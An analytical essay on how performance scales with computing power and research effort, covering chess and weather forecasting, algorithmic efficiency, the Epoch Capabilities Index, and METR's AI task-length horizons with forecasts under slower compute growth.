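Counting approvals gives every drug the same weight. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were designated as treatments for rare diseases, which each affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. A treatment for a common disease could do far more good. Healthy years of life would be a better unit, but using it need not change the shape of the returns. Cotton-Barratt gives an illustration in which investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Investment then doubles every 23 years, and each doubling adds about 14 months of healthy life.

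### Computing power in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected better data on inputs. (Peter Thompson, who studied Liberty ships, is a different researcher.) They measured computing power directly, in operations or chess positions per second where they could, and compared it with performance in five fields.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold computing | Variation explained | Data points | Growth of computing per year |
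|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 | 95% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33°F | 94% | 22 | 51% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 | 145% |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 70% |

They conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement, and that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains. Weather forecasting shows why computing needs rise so quickly. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block takes eight times as much computation. The average error of American three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the weather service's computing power grew by about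 half every year.

The percentages measure how closely performance followed computing power. Because both rose over time, this doesn't show how much of the improvement computing power caused. Thompson and colleagues answer that practitioners have tested the effect directly, for example by running a forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether twice the computing helps. This is good evidence that computing matters, but it doesn't establish the percentages. They also say their figure implicitly includes the better algorithms that larger computers require. In chess, they attribute only 12% to everything other than computing power, yet they cite an experiment suggesting that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in the 1990s.

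The protein and oil results are much weaker than the others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but found usable computing figures for only five of the protein-folding entries. For oil, they had to drop three of the four companies they meant to study, leaving only BP, and their estimates for it are too large to take literally. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and they estimate that this raised its success rate by more than 200 percentage points. They also estimate that drilling got harder by 14 points a year, which more than cancels that gain.

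Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The power law fits slightly worse than the straight line for chess and oil, better for Go, and about equally well for weather and proteins. With exponents this small, the two are hard to tell apart. At a million gigaflops (a measure of computing speed), the straight line gives a three-day forecast error of 3.0°F and the power law gives 3.1°F. With a thousand times more computing power, they would give 2.0°F and 2.4°F. It is therefore less certain that progress was linear than that each gain took a large multiple of computing power.

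### Ratings and winning odds

For chess, a power law in the rating itself makes little sense, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the fitted exponent without changing any prediction about who beats whom. Only differences matter. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the odds of winning are

odds = 10^(D/400),

so a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning. (Chess ratings count a draw as half a win.)

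A rating is therefore the logarithm of what statisticians call Bradley-Terry strength. If one player has twice another's strength, the odds are two to one. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 60 Elo points, close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the Deep Blue team expected. Each doubling then multiplies the odds by 10^(60/400), or 1.41, so the odds follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The table shows the effect against an opponent that starts equally strong and doesn't improve.

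| Doublings of computing | Elo gain | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If computing doubles at regular intervals, a chess program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its win rate eventually almost stops rising. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise contrasts winning odds, which have no upper limit, with win rates, which cannot pass 100%. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing means that the odds grow as computing to the power of 0.6. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019, so their odds against a fixed opponent grew by 24% a year. Thompson and colleagues present their chess data as linear progress, but the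 data fit Eth's account well when progress is measured in odds.

Experiments with board games strengthen the case for the power law because the researchers varied the computing themselves instead of relying on trends over time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), programs that taught themselves Hex won about two-thirds of their games against opponents with half the computing. Those are odds of two to one, so strength is proportional to computing and r is 1. The paper notes that a lottery gives the same result if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. The lottery is a simple version of searching for the best of many draws. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found power laws in Connect Four and Pentago.

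Odds are not the only reasonable unit, however. A player who wins two-thirds of single games wins 74% of best-of-three matches, so the odds rise from 2 to almost 3 without any change in skill. More luck in a game lowers the better player's odds, also without changing anyone's skill. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also doubts that winning odds capture what people mean by being good at chess. The best programs would almost never lose to a human, but few people would call them infinitely better at the game.

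### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same problem affects measures of AI progress. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from several dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each AI model. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so the index links easy and hard ones through the models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

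score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. They then find the values that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This is almost the formula for Elo ratings, with the benchmark as the opponent. Raising C by one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^α, which differs between benchmarks. The index is therefore a logarithmic scale by construction.

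Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line apart from a faster rise since 2024. They also compared C with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The two are related by

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58),

which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Epoch has since rescaled the index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

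The relation with training computation changes in the same way. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a fixed method, C rises by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation, which is a logarithmic return. But multiplying 0.168 by 3.69 gives 0.62, so the time horizon would be a power of computation with an exponent of about 0.6. The estimates for the separate families imply exponents from 0.44 to 0.74.

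Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also warns that absolute values mean nothing and that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. Lewis objects to the claim of linearity because the formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to one from 88% to 95%, and nothing outside the formula confirms that they are equal. A curve made of straight lines fits the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had the opposite impression.

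METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would be a larger advance than all previous AI research combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the exponential trend partly reflects how humans work. The timings also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers did some of them about ten times as fast as the people it hired to provide the timings. But if everyone were ten times as fast at every task, the horizon would still double at the same intervals, so the choice of people matters less for the trend than for the claim that a given task takes four hours.

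### What survives a change of unit

If a measure X rises by a fixed amount each year, 2^X grows by a constant percentage, so we can turn any linear trend into an exponential one by plotting 2^X instead of X. The claim that exponential growth is the default is therefore empty unless we have an independent reason to choose one measure over the other.

Requiring a true zero is reasonable because percentage growth is meaningless without one. Dollars per watt, transistors per square millimetre and hours of work have a true zero, but ratings and index points do not. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's current scale, but the gap was at least 35% on the original scale. Counts of discoveries have a true zero, though they depend on the standard used to decide what counts as a discovery.

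The choice of natural unit can still change r. Doubling transistor density means shrinking each transistor's width by a factor of 1.41, so 35% annual growth in density is 17.5% annual shrinkage in width. Both trends are exponential, but r is 5 for density and 2.5 for width. Comparing r between technologies is therefore risky even when every unit has a true zero.

A measure with a true zero doesn't guarantee exponential progress either. One such measure is how many days ahead forecasters can predict the weather with a given accuracy. In Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, a seven-day forecast with an error of 5°F takes about a million times as much computing as a three-day forecast with the same error, so each extra day takes roughly 30 times as much. Exponential growth in computing therefore adds days at a constant rate, even though days are as natural a unit as hours of work. This looks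 like a real exception to Eth's rule, because small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

A defender could limit the claim to quantities that people pay for, such as computing operations or watts of solar capacity. Lewis similarly considers money the least bad measure of AI progress, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends measuring usage and economic impact. This restriction is sensible, but a defender who adopts it gives up the idea that technology in general improves exponentially by default, because many improvements have no market price and prices also depend on competition and demand.

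A better defense is that part of the argument doesn't depend on the unit of progress. Under both power-law and logarithmic returns, reaching the next level of performance takes a fixed multiple of the input. If chess programs need ten times as much computing to gain 242 points, halving the growth rate of computing doubles the wait for that gain, whether we record it in ratings, odds or games won. Slower growth in input should therefore delay progress on every scale, and researchers can test this without agreeing on a unit.

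## Algorithms and AI software

A natural measure of progress in software is the amount of computation needed to get a fixed result. If a new training method matches an older language model's performance with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

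Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to measure software efficiency. The first fixes a test and a target score, then tracks how much computation programs need to reach it. The second fits an equation that predicts performance from computation and data, and attributes to software any improvement these don't explain. Neither is fully satisfactory, because software doesn't have a single level of efficiency. An improvement might save 90% of the computation on a large problem and none on a small one.

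### Returns to research in five kinds of software

The Jones law of motion, which relates the pace of progress to research effort, has three unknowns (θ, β and λ). Fitting it requires efficiency figures for at least four dates and a record of research input between them, and more data if progress is irregular. Among the kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues studied, only the free chess program Stockfish had enough data. They collected 255 measurements of its playing strength since 2013 and converted them into efficiency, treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes.

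They then looked for the parameter values that made Stockfish's history most probable, allowing for jumps like the one in 2020, when the program began using a neural network to evaluate positions. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times as high. With the fitted r, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain only 19% annual growth in efficiency. On this reading, most of Stockfish's progress came from catching up with the amount of testing its developers could already do, and progress should slow down.

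For the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress. They used the number of people publishing papers on the subject as the input.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Input | r | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 15 months | Tests per day | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | Authors | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.5 |
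| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | Authors | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | Authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.5 |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, and efficiency here means how little practice a program needs. Satisfiability solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

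The highest value, 3.5, has the weakest support. It relies on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to faster satisfiability solvers. Erdil and colleagues combined that finding with Moore's law to estimate that better algorithms doubled the solvers' speed every two years. The simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by 7–8% a year for both satisfiability solvers and linear programming, so the difference in r between them comes almost entirely from the progress figures.

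Measuring progress in computer vision differently also changes its r. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving every 15 months instead of every nine. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the simple ratio would be about 0.9 instead of 1.5.

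Short records leave r uncertain even when the measurements are good. If input and output both grow exponentially, the data determine the ratio of their growth rates but not β and λ separately. That ratio equals r only if the field has settled into steady growth. A field that is still catching up can look like a settled one for a decade, and telling them apart requires knowing β and λ. In the United States, for example, productivity and research effort moved together so closely after 1948 that 66 years of data contain about as much information on β and λ separately as three independent observations would.

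For the four fields with a single growth rate, Erdil and colleagues started with a range for r of about 0.03 to 37. For computer vision, the growth rate narrowed that range to between 0.8 and 2.4. Part of the narrowing comes from their starting assumption that input and output usually grow exponentially together, which is close to what Eth needs to show. They warn that the intervals also don't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives the most weight to the chess estimate.

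### Textbook algorithms

People tend to measure progress in fields that have progressed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduces this bias by taking its cases from 57 computer science textbooks. It identifies 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list, and traces their history through more than 1,100 papers. It counts only algorithms that always find the exact answer, and measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

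Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The typical family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

Problem size matters this much because a better algorithm often changes how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A simple sorting method takes about n² steps to sort n items, while a good one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million.

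These yearly averages, taken over several decades, also make occasional advances look like steady progress. The families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm. For one problem, arranging n items in the best possible search tree, the first method took exponentially many steps. Two advances in 1971 reduced this to slightly more than n steps, and no later exact method has beaten that.

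These results count against any claim that algorithms improve exponentially by default. They don't directly test the power law, because Sherry and Thompson didn't measure research input. Some of the unchanged families may have attracted little research, while others had already reached a mathematical limit. More research can't improve a family that has reached its limit, so the power law fails there. AI may be different because its programs rarely have a provably best version. That is a reason to study AI separately instead of assuming it follows a general rule.

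### How fast language models improve

Better algorithms reduce the computing that language models need for a given result by an estimated factor of between about three and 60 a year. Over two years, that compounds to a factor of nine at the low end and 3,600 at the high end.

The lowest of these figures covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 230 models and found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Developers now do much more after pretraining. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that training models to reason at length helps about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation. For the whole process, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold.

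Two estimates from December 2025 are also higher than the pretraining figure. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, put progress at about sixfold a year. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, gave a range of 16-fold to 60-fold.

A calculation with the capability scale behind Epoch's index shows that a modest disagreement about how much capability rises with computation can explain most of the range in these figures. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale. At the average rate at which Meta's Llama models improved with extra computation, that gain would take a 26-fold increase in computation. Training computation grew four- to fivefold a year, which leaves a factor of about six for better algorithms and data. That factor falls to about 3.5 if the calculation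 uses the most responsive of the three Llama families, and rises to more than 20 if it uses the least responsive.

The choice of models can also bias the results. Models trained with more computation tend to look more efficient, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the total estimated gain about tenfold. Estimates also differ in how they treat data. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, which companies can buy or produce without inventing a new algorithm. Public figures for training computation have been unreliable since 2024, so the most recent rates are the least certain.

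### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading type of network before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped considerably. Adding published estimates for other inventions raised the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold or so that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied by 2023.

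They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the computing typical of notable models in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to divide their computing better between larger models and more training data, which adds another factor of 3.7. This gain also grows with scale.

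With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about 20% of all gains to the transformer, though it noted that this might be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more computing.

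The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments on networks with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the trends might change at larger sizes. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the main conclusion is fairly robust even if the exact total is not.

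If they are right, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose companies train the same kind of modern transformer with more computing each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a standard transformer stays at a factor of two, which would count as no progress. The advantage over the LSTM would keep growing exponentially even if every AI researcher stopped work, as long as companies kept increasing their computing. Dividing that 63% by the growth rate of the number of researchers would therefore give a value of r that wouldn't measure what the researchers contributed.

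*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that progress has favoured large models but offers another possible reason. Companies expected their computing power to keep growing, so they had an incentive to look for methods that work best at large scale. If computing power had stopped growing, researchers might have found more improvements for models of a fixed size, but the historical record can't show what they would have found.

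### Researchers or computing power?

Even a perfect measure of efficiency would not show what produced the gains. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses threefold growth for researchers, computing for experiments and pretraining efficiency alike, which gives

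r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

With the same growth in input, the 2.1-fold estimate of progress gives an r of 0.7, a tenfold estimate gives 2.1, and a 60-fold estimate gives 3.7.

Counting only one input causes a more serious problem. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and computing for experiments triples. An analyst who counts only researchers gets an r of 1.6 and expects a doubling of researchers to triple efficiency eventually. But if researchers and computing contribute equally, some of the gain came from computing, and doubling the researchers alone would raise efficiency by only about 53%.

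*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But the estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, satisfiability solvers and linear programming all count authors and leave out computing. Chess is the exception, because each Fishtest test requires both a proposed change and the computing to try it. The chess estimate, which has the best data, therefore does not measure the returns to researchers alone.

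*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes that better hardware drives better algorithms. On this view, programmers always have plenty of ideas but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. The post also suggests a test. Once clock speeds levelled off, computers improved mainly at doing many steps at once. If hardware drives algorithms, algorithms that run many steps at once should keep improving at the old rate, while others should improve more slowly.

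*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing for experiments as the only research input, then adds researchers as a check. Halving the growth of computing reduces growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by 50% in the original version and by about 45% when researchers are included. However, the check assumes that a shortage of either researchers or computing never completely blocks the other.

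### Can researchers replace computing?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back progress. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each taxi needs a driver. Suppose researchers and computing start with equal weight, and a company hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more computers. Its effective research input rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

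*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their computing per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by more than doubling their computing per employee, σ is above 1. The estimate, from 27 yearly observations across the four companies, was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing are good substitutes.

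Another version of the analysis assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. These experiments get more expensive as the AI models grow, even while computing gets cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more computing.

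The second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so the data can't show how companies adjusted it. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate isn't robust either. When they calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the point at which the inputs stop being good substitutes.

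*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these findings inconclusive, and later work has not settled the question. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research.

A company could get a much better answer by randomly giving some of its research teams more people, some more computing, some both and some neither. If σ is 1, the separate gains should multiply. For example, if extra people alone and extra computing alone each speed up a team's progress by 30%, both together should speed it up by 69%. A combined gain of 80% would mean that each depends on the other, while a gain of 60% would mean that each can partly replace the other.

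This would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests two cheaper versions. A company could give teams extra AI assistance instead of extra staff, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both. Their guesses would be weaker evidence, since few managers have seen one input double while the other stayed fixed. A full experiment should also limit some teams to small training runs while giving them the same total computing. If those teams fell behind, it would suggest that progress depends on large experiments and that even very good researchers could not make up for a lack of them.

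## AI task length and computing power

More efficient software matters to users mainly because it lets AI systems do more. METR measures what these systems can do by the length of the tasks they complete, in hours of human work. Eth had the trend in task length in mind when he offered his explanation, so it is a natural test of whether progress follows a power law in research input. Computing power is the input with the best records.

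### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

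Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow ones). For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

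probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has an s of about 0.86, and should complete about a fifth of five-hour tasks.

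The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), growing about 3.4-fold a year, though growth may have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. An exponential curve explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than the horizon of any single system. All the systems attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks were unusually easy, every horizon would be longer but the growth rate would not change much. Errors in the growth rate also matter more for forecasts. At a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would take about 4.8 years to grow from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1 to one month of work (167 hours). If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take about seven months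 longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. A forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the causes of the growth persist.

The tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 complications, such as limited resources or unclear feedback, and found that each one lowered success rates by about eight percentage points for tasks of the same length. But success rates improved at similar speeds on messier and tidier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks.

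A harder problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard curves did.

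They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding makes a simple power law between computing and horizon length less plausible. If more computing makes AI systems steadily more able, horizons should lengthen quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards, so the exponent would change. GPT-4, at about four minutes, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 29 minutes, both fall within the range where horizons should lengthen quickly.

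### Why training loss doesn't settle the matter

A power law between computing and AI performance was well known before METR's work, but for a different measure of performance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as a power of the computation used to train it. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training data. The formula includes a minimum loss that remains no matter how much computing is used.

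We need a second relation to get from loss to task length. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing halves the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor. If each halving triples the time horizon, the horizon grows as a power of computing. But exponential growth in computing brings only linear growth in the horizon if each halving adds 30 minutes. The Chinchilla formula is compatible with both cases. Training after pretraining can also lengthen the tasks models complete without improving their predictions.

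### From computing growth to horizon growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker skip loss and relate the time horizon to computing directly. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The product A × C is effective compute. If developers double either algorithmic efficiency or training computation, effective compute doubles, and the effect on the horizon is the same.

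The second equation is the Jones law of motion for A, with the computing used for experiments, E, as the only research input. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect A's growth to approach that rate within months because computing grows so quickly, and they ignore the delay.

If F is a power law with exponent γ, then the growth rate of Y is γ times the growth rate of effective compute:

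growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research computing. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total computing.

The first two factors are constants, so if the growth rate of computing halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The product of the first two factors is then 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.9. Historically, OpenAI's computing and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the observed ratio of the two growth rates is about 1. In Eth's terms, r is roughly 1, and each doubling of computing eventually leads to roughly one doubling of task length.

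In this model, slower growth in computing holds back progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Kwa and colleagues instead expect developers to respond to limits on computing by investing more in algorithms, which would make up part of the loss. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving the growth of computing would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter. The model predicts a larger cut because it assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that nothing can replace the computing those experiments use.

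Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that F is a power law because computing and task length have both grown at constant rates, which requires γ to be constant. This is Sahal's algebra again, and it works for any input that grows exponentially. They report that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, so the same reasoning would make task length a power of the number of employees, with an exponent of about 2.6. The historical trends therefore cannot show that computing was responsible for the growth.

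### Models that differ only in size

Better evidence comes from families of AI models that a developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models within two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If they are right, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training computation should be a straight line within each family, with the same slope in both.

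Most of the time horizons in the comparison were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were also run on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does it. The resulting 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude in computing power. The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used a single slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. With a γ of 0.45, ten times the training computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

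The largest models fell below the line. Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest had little data for its size and used its extra computing inefficiently. The analysis adjusted for this by using the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculating the least computing that could have achieved it. Using this figure as the input raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949. The curve still seemed to flatten slightly at the top, and an equation that allowed for diminishing returns raised R² to 0.972.

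This is the most direct evidence for a power law between computing and task length, because the amount of computing varied while the methods stayed the same, but it is still limited. Each model appears once for every benchmark, so there are far fewer than 30 independent comparisons. With so few models, a power law is hard to distinguish from a gently flattening curve, and the two could give very different horizons over another four orders of magnitude of computing. The models are also older than the leading systems, which get more of their ability from training after pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't consider the result decisive.

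The longer record provides a check on the estimate of γ. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computation used to train the leading models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025. With a γ of 0.45, that increase would lengthen horizons only about 65-fold, but they lengthened about 3,300-fold. Better algorithms would have to account for the remaining factor of 50, which means improving roughly fourfold a year. That rate is within the range of published estimates, so the value of γ is plausible, but the range is so wide that many other values would also fit.

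### When computing grows more slowly

If the relation holds, forecasts of computing power can be used to forecast task length. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed OpenAI's research computing since 2018 from its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection of its spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed that growth would continue at the rate projected for the final year. They also assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate.

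On this path, computing grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is a little more than two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so more of its progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every seven months for the next five doublings, then every 21 months. A milestone six doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 42 months late.

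Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the curve that flattens at the top, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The difference between the curves is barely visible in the Llama and Qwen data, so the direction of the forecast is more reliable than its dates.

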